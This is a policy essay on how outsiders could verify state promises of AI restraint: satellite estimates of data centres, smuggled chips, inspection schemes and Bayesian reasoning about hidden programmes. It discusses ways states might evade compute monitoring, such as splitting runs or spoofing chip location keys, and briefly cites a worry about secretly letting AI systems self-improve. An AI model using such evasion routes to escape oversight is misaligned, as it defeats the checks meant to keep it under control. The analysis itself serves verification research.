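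An observer can revise his confidence during those eight years. If an open government announces every reversal and he has heard of none, he can keep his confidence in its promise at 0.8. A closed government can change course without telling anyone, so his confidence in its promise should keep falling. Openness is therefore valuable mainly because it lets others know when to stop believing a promise. Biden's order was open in this way, since anyone could read of its revocation the same day. The April doctrine and the classified annex to the June memorandum are not, and both concern military uses of AI, where a late warning would be most dangerous.

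A promise that changes often is also useful for less time. The June memorandum requires the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year. This is sensible for a rule about fast-moving technology, but it gives other governments less reason to plan around the current text.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would write the directive's standard of human judgement and its review process into law. The act would require autonomous weapons to let operators intervene and to record how they chose their targets. It would also forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, replacing part of what Trump had rescinded five days earlier. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If the provisions become law, a future president will need Congress to repeal them, but could still classify the evidence of how well the Pentagon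 complies.

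## What can be seen from outside: chips, power and data centres

To train the largest AI models, developers need buildings that cover dozens of football fields and use as much electricity as a city. A government can hardly hide such buildings, though it can classify its weapons reviews. Anyone can buy satellite pictures of them, at prices that start around $15 per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Outsiders therefore know much more about the hardware behind AI than about the orders that govern its use.

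A large AI project leaves traces before its data centre is built. Its owner must buy chips from a small number of suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the fast memory used with them. Later signs include cleared land, power lines, cooling equipment and job advertisements for engineers.

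Researchers can reveal a project even by ceasing to publish. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence of a government AI project, because companies also hire researchers and stop them from publishing.

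### From a photograph to a number of chips

*Methodology*, by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, explains how to make an estimate from a picture. To identify a data centre, analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which warehouses and factories rarely have together. A warehouse of the same size would have trucks and loading bays around its edges.

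Cooling is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that analysts often have little direct information about a site's power and have to infer it from the cooling. They count the cooling units, measure the fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove by comparing it with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then allow for heat from lighting and power supplies to estimate the power available to the computers. Dividing that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips. Multiplying this number by each chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the total in H100-equivalents.

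Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They used a model to estimate the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Epoch has learned the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly exact in both. Its estimates of the power supplied to computing equipment are rougher, and Epoch thinks they are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible amount for a building of that size.

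Inferring chips from power is less reliable. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW two years later. Compute would grow by a factor of about 4.5 while power rose by two thirds, because newer chips do more work per watt. A picture would show the extra cooling but not the new chips. Epoch usually infers the type of chip from what the owner seems to have been buying a few months earlier. This is reasonable for Google, but it would be much harder for a Chinese ministry whose suppliers are unknown to outsiders.

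Public documents make American sites easier to check. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and power. A Chinese analyst who counts the cooling fans in a satellite image of a Texas site can compare that count with the permit, while an American analyst studying a site in Inner Mongolia may have only the image to work from.

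Archived satellite images also show when a site was built, which helps distinguish deception from a later change of policy. If builders cleared the land for a forbidden site a year before a minister denied having one, it is hard to argue that the denial was true at the time. The dates are approximate. According to Epoch AI, low-resolution images arrive about every three days when clouds allow, but sharp ones are sporadic, and its analysts assume by default that a site starts operating 150 days after the roof goes on.

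Two specialists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they do not show the number or type of chips, or how much power the chips draw. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images are still good for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. It studied one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found at each that the company's announcements did not match what was happening there. A broad estimate may be enough to judge a statement of restraint, because the difference between 150,000 and 200,000 chips matters little to an observer who wants to know whether a state has secretly built a site of roughly that size.

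### How much the public has located

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that in November 2025 Epoch's public database covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 per cent. By mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 per cent, across 86 sites. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is no doubt wide partly because the world total is an estimate from chip sales.

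The other half of the world's AI compute is not secret. The database began with the largest American sites and still consists mostly of American ones, and Epoch says that many smaller sites could add up to a significant share. Researchers know more about who owns chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's figures, report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are somewhere in China, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think that researchers could trace many of these too with more work, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

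How easily a data centre can be detected depends mostly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs an unusual amount of cooling equipment for such a small building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling looks like a hotel's or a hospital's. Joshua Clymer, an AI researcher, built a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that level. Electricity records can be ambiguous too, since paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load all day and night.

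The 10 MW threshold rests mainly on this one open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. The two researchers also say that outsiders cannot rule out that a state is hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger would be hard to conceal.

Better chips will make the threshold less reassuring. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site would hold the equivalent of 41,000 H100s after three years, and its cooling would look the same from above.

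### Chips that reached China against American rules

Chips that official sales records no longer track are the hardest to locate, and many of them are in China. In May, Fortune (2026) described a growing list of smuggling cases. The most careful public estimate of the total is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published on 29 April. It covers chips that physically entered China in breach of American export controls up to the end of 2025, but not chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

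Epoch estimated the quantity in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain on their way to China, according to indictments and press investigations. These add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine tenths of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China, although they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth arrived. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the rest went to China, and Epoch allows that none may have.

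Epoch's median guess is that 25 per cent of smuggling is discovered, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote in the same study gives 10 to 60). Epoch based this partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects the rate to be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Before applying the rate, Epoch discounted the cases for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, so its estimate is not simply 300,000 divided by a quarter, or 1.2 million.

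The resale estimate is based on the number of dealers that reporters found in China and the quantities they seemed to sell. Epoch raised the result somewhat to account for buyers who arrange their own imports.

| Estimate of smuggled chips | Period | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
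| Epoch AI, from resale | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch borrowed part of the think tank's method for its resale estimate. Some of the same cases appear on both sides of Epoch's calculation. The combined interval is narrower than either of the two intervals it combines. This is justified only to the extent that their errors are unrelated, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

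In the study's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. Counting only legal imports and Chinese production would therefore have badly underestimated China's capability. The study also shows that several hundred thousand H100-equivalents can cross a border without outsiders being able to list where they ended up.

Smuggling of AI chips into China is little evidence that the Chinese state is running a secret programme. Chinese companies would want the chips for ordinary business whether or not the army had a secret project, so smuggling is about equally probable in either case. In the diversion cases known so far, the chips went through middlemen, and one broker was arranging a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so a company that installs them has no need to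 hide them from its own government.

Beijing could probably stop some of this trade, so it is fair to say that Beijing tolerates it. But Beijing has also limited China's supply of Nvidia chips, by restricting imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its ban on that model in July 2025. Evidence of a state programme would have to show more than tolerance, such as an army institute paying for the chips or a ministry assigning them to a project whose existence it denies. Even then, using American chips would not in itself break any Chinese declaration described so far, because none includes a promise to do without them.

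### How much a state could hide

The smuggled chips escaped one country's export rules, but a state hiding a programme from an arms control agreement would face a different search. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of forecasters, has tried to estimate how much such a state could hide. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the group's Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would declare their chips and audit each other's data centres.

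In a supplement on covert projects, the group assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China starts an equally competent effort to divert chips a year before the agreement. On those assumptions, it estimates that China could have between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) when the agreement begins, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

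The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so those percentages would amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The supplement's median is about 1.5 million, more than twice Epoch's median for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That estimate covers what China could acquire and doesn't account for the chance that someone finds the project later. The word "unambiguous" is also compatible with American intelligence having strong suspicions.

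The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of Plan A, gives the same estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a state training a military AI on the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The forecasters reason that progress depends heavily on compute, so a project with so little would advance slowly. But they had different intuitions about covert projects and still describe themselves as very uncertain.

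The group's estimate covers only Chinese cheating. A Chinese planner would want the same estimate for American cheating, and that figure might well be higher. Nvidia is an American company and TSMC depends on American customers, so Washington would find it easier than Beijing to learn where the chips went. The Pentagon also has long experience running programmes that only a few members of Congress know about.

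Critics have questioned how well Plan A deals with secret projects. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a greater danger than the forecasters do, but from a different source. Under the plan, companies and countries would keep accumulating compute while holding back from the most dangerous research. If one of them secretly let its AI systems improve themselves, Forethought argues, it could have superintelligence "within a week". Finding every hidden chip would not remove this danger, because the chips involved would all be in declared data centres.

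In the public discussion of Plan A, one reader argued that a covert project would be less dangerous if countries dismantled their advanced chips instead. A state with a secret AI would then probably have to build robots and more chips to benefit from it, and other countries would notice because both would otherwise be rare. Under Plan A, robots and chips would be common, so the same build-up would be easier to miss. The argument is persuasive if the state plans to conquer the world, but less so if it plans espionage or cyberattacks, which need no robots.

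In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander is more reassuring about the possibility that a state could do without large data centres by linking ordinary devices. The largest successful training run spread over many places has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on phones and home computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply, which no government could manage in secret.

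The 0.1 to 1.4 per cent range is best treated as an informed guess about a hypothetical agreement. For now, a better guide to what outsiders might miss is the roughly one million chips, about 5 per cent of the world's total, that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for, although most of these probably have ordinary owners.

### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose that an observer puts the chance that a state has a covert programme at 0.2. Analysts search for it by a method that would find such a programme with probability 0.7 and never raises a false alarm. They find nothing. The probability of a programme falls to

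0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.07.

If the search had only a 0.2 chance of success, the probability would fall only to

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.17.

Finding no sign of a project is good evidence of restraint if the project would need a large new data centre, but almost worthless if it would need few chips and no new buildings. A detection rate of 0.7 might be reasonable for a new site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which Scher and Thiergart estimate at about 130 MW. The lower rate fits a military software project much better. A team adapting an existing model to recognise vehicles in drone video might need a few dozen chips for a few weeks, in a building the army has owned for years. It would not clear land or order transformers, and it might not hire anyone new.

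An observer who suspects both kinds of programme should therefore lower his suspicion of a large one much more than his suspicion of a small one. If he starts with a probability of 0.1 for each (and thinks the state would not run both), the empty search lowers these to 0.03 for the large one and 0.09 for the small one. His remaining suspicion is mostly about software, and more satellite pictures will do little to settle it.

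Repeating a weak search helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. If five such searches each had a 0.2 chance of finding a hidden project and all found nothing, the probability that one exists would fall from 0.2 to 0.08. But a project too small to show up in this year's images will probably be too small next year as well, and then the probability will stay near 0.17, its value after one failed search, however many times analysts look.

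The public hears only part of what governments find. An intelligence agency may keep a discovery quiet to protect a source, or because its government wants to keep negotiating. If the agency has a 0.7 probability of finding a programme that exists, but discloses only half of its discoveries, a newspaper reader has a 0.35 chance of hearing about a real programme. A reader who initially thought there was a 0.2 probability that a programme existed should lower it to 0.14 after hearing nothing.

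A state that is keeping its word has a reason to make itself easier to search. If a search that found nothing would cut its neighbour's estimate of the chance that it is cheating to 0.07, instead of 0.17 as now, the neighbour would trust the state more without the state changing what it does. This is one reason for agreed monitoring, including the inspections of undeclared sites that Baker and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

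### What a visible data centre leaves open

Analysts who have measured a data centre well may still not know who uses it. Epoch's entry for the Omaha site names Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user but marks this "speculative", even though the site belongs to a famous company in an open country. Cloud companies rent out their chips, often under secret contracts. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out that American and Chinese companies sometimes lease space in the same building, so analysts with the correct address may not be able to tell which country's engineers are working there.

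Ownership records are of limited help in judging whether a data centre is military. Strider, a company that sells intelligence, reported with a partner organisation that 88 of 856 bodies involved in building China's AI data centres had at least one documented tie to the army, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. It concluded that the construction was meant to serve military ends from the start. That does not follow, because a single tie to a sanctioned organisation is weak evidence of what a data centre is for. By the same standard, a Chinese analyst could call most large American data centres military, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon contract for cloud computing.

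A site's size suggests who approved it. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of power supplied for computing, so 100 MW would cost nearly $4 billion at that rate. Beijing could plausibly have overlooked a $70,000 order for ring magnets, but no laboratory director could spend billions and connect to the national grid without senior officials noticing. If a large forbidden site were discovered, a government's claim that subordinates had disobeyed it would therefore be hard to believe, though the same claim would be much more believable for a small software project. However, senior officials might have approved even a large data centre for weather forecasting and never learned what else ran on it.

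A declared use of compute can be implausible enough to raise suspicion. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of compute for weather simulations. But a company could give a believable account of most of its work and leave out a small part.

Research on better training methods is even harder to see from outside. If a team finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, it can do twice as much training with the chips it has, without installing any more cooling equipment. The team may test the method on small models first, and a few people who remember how it works can take it to another laboratory. If a government broke a pledge not to research a dangerous technique, satellite analysts would therefore see almost no sign of it, at least until someone used the technique on a large scale.

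Military use is also hard to detect at acknowledged data centres. Epoch AI says that the sites it tracks typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site that already answers questions for millions of customers could also run a targeting program for a few hundred officers. Even with a perfect record of the site's electricity use, an outsider could not distinguish the extra load from the daily variation.

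## What inspection could confirm and why it cannot confirm intent

Outsiders can learn what a shared data centre is running only if the owner lets them go inside or attach instruments to its machines. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to this. Researchers have worked out how the two countries might check a promise, although the countries have not yet made one.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) suggests a rule that is convenient for testing the paper's ideas. The United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance and let monitors follow it, and any undeclared run of that size would be a breach. Each side could still train whatever it liked. Daley thinks both might want this if they expect to go on developing AI and doubt that a small lead would last. A state that hoped to turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance would refuse,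 because advance notice of its runs would help its rival catch up.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 executive order. An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in ordinary training. A run at the threshold would need about 2.9 million chip-days, or about a month on 100,000 chips.

### Checking the rule step by step

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared runs took place as described, that those runs met any conditions attached to them, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding a large stock of chips elsewhere. A cheat need only defeat one of these checks. If inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden site only three times in ten, a sensible cheat will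 hide a site, and the other checks will hardly matter.

Inspection would begin with an inventory of chips. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and leaving cameras to show whether any are removed. Samples would often be enough. If an owner had moved 1 per cent of its declared chips elsewhere, an inspector who asked to see 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

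A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this among the methods that export officials do not yet use but could adopt with existing technology, and recommends using export controls to practise for wider agreements. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

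The owner of a known data centre would then have to explain how it used its chips. In compute accounting, the owner adds up the chip-days its declared work needed and shows that too few are left for a secret run. Inspectors could check the sum with power sensors. If the chips drew more power than the declared work required, or the work took suspiciously long, something else was probably running.

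Compute accounting leaves a margin of error, which matters more as the number of sites grows. A site with 100,000 H100s has 9 million chip-days in a quarter. If its owner can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 450,000 are about a sixth of what a run at the threshold needs. Ten such sites would have 4.5 million unexplained chip-days, enough for a whole run if engineers could link the sites efficiently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a run among several cloud providers to splitting a bank transfer to stay below the amount that triggers a report. Money usually passes through a bank that can notice the pattern, but a ministry with its own chips could split a run without using a cloud provider that might notice.

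To confirm a declared training run, inspectors could repeat small parts of it. Developers usually save copies of a model during training. The inspectors would choose a few stretches between saved copies at random, repeat the training with the declared data and code, and check whether they got nearly the same result. They would need precautions against records forged to pass this test. They would also need machines that both sides trust, because the test uses the company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster whose chips belong to the inspectors, while the inspected side controls what information leaves the room, which in the strictest version is only a yes or a no.

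To find undeclared sites, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for buildings, since a large run might be spread over many small sites. Tracking would be easier for new chips than for those already sold, such as the ones smuggled into China.

Baker and colleagues also propose making it easier for staff to report a breach. Companies would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors had secured, and every visit would last the same length of time so that nobody could tell who had talked. Employees could use a supervised computer to check their employer's declarations about their own work. Many people might know something, since the published lists of contributors have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each person who knew of a breach had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of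 the others, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of hearing about it that year if 100 people knew, but only a 10 per cent chance if ten did. A careful government would therefore keep the group small and choose loyal people. The government may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Six layers, three of them unfinished

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could cover all four tasks without the others.

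| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips sign a record of what they ran | On sale in limited forms, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Designs and early research; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors and repeated calculations | Compare power use and results with the declarations | Simple meters exist, but parts of the analysis are unsolved |
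| Whistleblower programmes | Help staff report breaches safely | Common in other fields and nearly ready |
| Interviews | Let inspectors question staff | Well established in other fields and nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence through people, computers and communications | Already operating |

The three layers that rely on people could start soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The three technical layers are further off. In a pilot with Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute used chip security features to test an AI system confidentially. But researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024 alone. A flaw in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore expect the technical layers to remain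 open to evasion until research progresses substantially.

In a November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They considered one exception especially promising, a secure processor fitted beside an existing AI chip to check what the chip does, and thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in a 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their summary table assumes five years of serious effort.

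It is doubtful whether those years have begun. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for work on such secure processors in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware methods in 2025. That is very little compared with the cost of one gigawatt of data centre capacity, about $38 billion. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is still recommending the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

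*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. The record would help inspectors check declared runs and look for undeclared work on known machines, but not find hidden machines. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, in which the owner commits to its records before the inspectors choose which to examine, so it cannot alter only the records they pick.

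### Access that reassures also exposes

Even finished instruments would be useless if no army allowed them into its data centres. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state must let its rival see enough to be sure that it is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information against it in a war. This is possible for some weapons, but for others any inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival would also be dangerous to accept.

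In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why inspecting technologies with both civilian and military uses often exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. If a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, inspectors have to look closely. If it is also closely integrated with the rest of the economy and the armed forces, they will see unrelated secrets when they do. Missile silos cause little trouble because they are easy to recognize as military and are largely separate from other work. A fermenter is harder to inspect because it looks much the same whatever it is making and may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets.

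Inspectors can easily distinguish a large training cluster from a warehouse, but would find it hard to tell whether a training run on its chips is forbidden or permitted. Many of those chips also do unrelated work for companies, armies or both. At a site with 100,000 H100s, for example, four fifths of the work might be commercial and the rest military. If inspectors measured the whole site's power use and checked the commercial work, they could calculate the army's share by subtraction. After a year they would know how much computing the army normally uses, and could notice when it suddenly used more, perhaps because it was preparing an operation.

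The army could insist on excluding its fifth of the site from the measurements. But the 20,000 chips in that fifth could complete a run at the threshold in 145 days, so the rival would have no assurance about the work it most wanted to check. This problem applies in both countries, since both armies rely partly on private suppliers.

States sometimes accept the risks of disclosure. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, although this helped each to target them. An inventory of AI chips would be a comparable disclosure. Records of what the chips computed are much more sensitive, because a rival could copy a finished model from them and use it.

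### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a full ban would have required inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides had other disagreements too, but they never settled on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

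Daley argues that no seismologist could have calculated the right number of inspections. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet Union had 30 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding the test and seven a 23 per cent chance. Whether either number was enough depended on how dangerous one secret test would have been and how much a cheat feared being caught. Each visit would also have given the inspectors a chance to spy.

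Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how both supporters and opponents of a test ban used technical doubts. A state could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavern. Opponents assumed that this would be easy and said that any remaining risk was too much, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavern unnoticed. The same could happen with an AI threshold. Somebody could always describe another way to split or disguise a training run, and some of these objections would be sound while others would be attempts to defeat the agreement.

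Daley argues from this history that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A laboratory's records of chip use may show when it runs experiments and how reliable its machines are, especially if a rival combines them with satellite pictures and job advertisements. As AI improves, the rival can infer more from the same records, including old ones it has kept. The inspected state therefore hands over less. The inspecting state is then less certain and asks for more, and domestic opponents of the deal use its uncertainty to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the inspected state's fear of spying.

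The loop is plausible, but better analysis could also make agreement easier, because it lets inspectors reach the same confidence with less data. Suppose inspectors now need ten records, each revealing one unit of secrets. If better tools reduce the number to four but extract two units from each, total exposure falls from ten units to eight and agreement becomes easier. If the tools extract three units from each, exposure rises to twelve. Daley reasons about the loop without measuring it, so he shows that better monitoring could narrow the room for agreement but not that it will.

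More intrusive inspection and more agreement can also go together, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of checking missiles with helping to make the treaty possible. It also owed a great deal to Gorbachev, so it is weak evidence about the effect of technology alone.

### What the optimists would reply

Harack and colleagues would probably accept Daley's description of the danger. They assumed that armies and spies would use AI for secret work, that treaties might have to cover that work, that developers could spread training over many small sites, and that better methods would get more out of the same chips. They still think rules for data centres are feasible. In one of their schemes, simple monitoring hardware would send its evidence to a jointly checked data centre, which would analyse it without revealing the contents to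 either side. If this worked, inspectors could detect breaches much better without learning much more about anything else.

Daley asks for almost the same thing, which he calls filterability. He wants technology to separate the answer about compliance from everything else in the records, and he wants the inspected state to be able to verify what the inspectors took and kept. He doubts that anyone can build this well enough to withstand a hostile state, and he adds that it would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the answer with what they know from other sources. The disagreement is therefore mostly about unfinished engineering. The Oxford view seems more likely to be right for a commercial data centre, but Daley's worry is harder to dismiss when an army shares the site, because a single failure could expose military plans as well as a company's methods.

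The AI Futures Project would reply that much of the research under its Plan A would be open, leaving fewer secrets for inspectors to steal. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. They estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If these figures are about right, cost would not prevent inspection.

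But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that sharing research would give Chinese companies time and knowledge to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse to allow, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. He adds that the plan's own review of its verification methods lists core work as not started or behind schedule. The plan's authors individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and they estimate a 48 per cent chance that such an agreement would collapse or be badly damaged within ten years.

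*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, so a low chance of it happening doesn't refute it. In the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's defenders concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more. This is a fair reply to the charge that neither side would ever be interested, but it doesn't show that both would be interested at the same time, which a treaty requires.

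Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as notifications and managed access to declared civilian clusters. The parties could learn from these whether the instruments leak information. They would learn nothing about armies, though, and a government that wanted to cheat would know to put its chips outside the declared clusters.

### Inspecting a divided government

The defence ministry would probably demand an exemption before it let its government sign. A complete exemption would ruin the rule, but a limited one might not. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on how many chips an organisation owns is simpler to verify than a rule on what it does with them, because inspectors need only look for undeclared chips. The two governments could therefore let each army keep a private stock equivalent to 5,000 H100s without disclosing how it is used. Such a stock would take about 19 months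 to complete a run at the threshold. The limit would have to measure processing performance rather than the number of chips, or each new generation of chips would enlarge the exemption. It would also have to fall as better methods achieved more with each operation.

Even with such an exemption, people who dislike the promise would have to carry it out. Daley writes that a government would need help from laboratories, cloud providers, chip manufacturers, export officials and intelligence agencies, among others. Friedman adds that in the United States private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and the courts protect property, so a president cannot simply order inspections everywhere. In China, the army and the security service would have to admit foreigners to places that Chinese civilian officials may never have entered. The Russian defence ministry kept its main biological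 laboratories closed after Yeltsin's government agreed to visits. A hostile agency could likewise hold up AI inspections by arguing for years about what counts as a training run.

Inspection can also help a leader who is sincere. A president who depends on his defence ministry to report on its own activities learns a good deal when foreign inspectors report a discrepancy. In the example of the four agencies, the risk that some agency would disobey was about one in five even if the leader was certain to be sincere. Inspectors look at the agencies' machines directly, so their findings apply no matter who gave the orders.

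Domestic change can help an agreement as well as hurt it. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), by Jane Vaynman, argues that the uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to control arms, according to the book's page on New Books Network.

### Telling a lie from disobedience

Suppose inspectors find 30,000 chips being used for a large run at an undeclared site. The discovery shows that the state has broken the rule, but not who approved it. Computer records might show which unit started the run. Interviews might reveal more, since the staff of a secret project include officials who ordered or coordinated it, but a deceitful government would have chosen people who could keep to a cover story.

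Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could produce better evidence by requiring each government to report breaches on its own territory, which it should usually notice before foreigners do. Reporting a breach would indicate that an agency or company was responsible rather than the government, which would itself come under suspicion if it stayed silent.

Some invented numbers show how much this could tell an observer. He starts out thinking that deception and internal non-compliance are equally likely. A deceived government would discover and report the site before the inspectors did with probability 0.6, and a lying government would do so with probability 0.05, perhaps to sacrifice a subordinate. If the government reports first, the probability of deception falls to

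0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.08.

If it stays silent, the probability rises to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.70.

A government's silence is weaker evidence than an early report because an honest government may not have known there was anything to report. A report made the day after inspectors ask for access is very weak evidence.

The government's response over the next few weeks would provide more evidence of whether it had lied or its agency had disobeyed it. A government that had been disobeyed has a reason to open the files, preserve the records and let inspectors question senior officers alone, while one that had lied has a reason to delay. Neither response is conclusive, because an embarrassed government might also protect military secrets unrelated to the breach.

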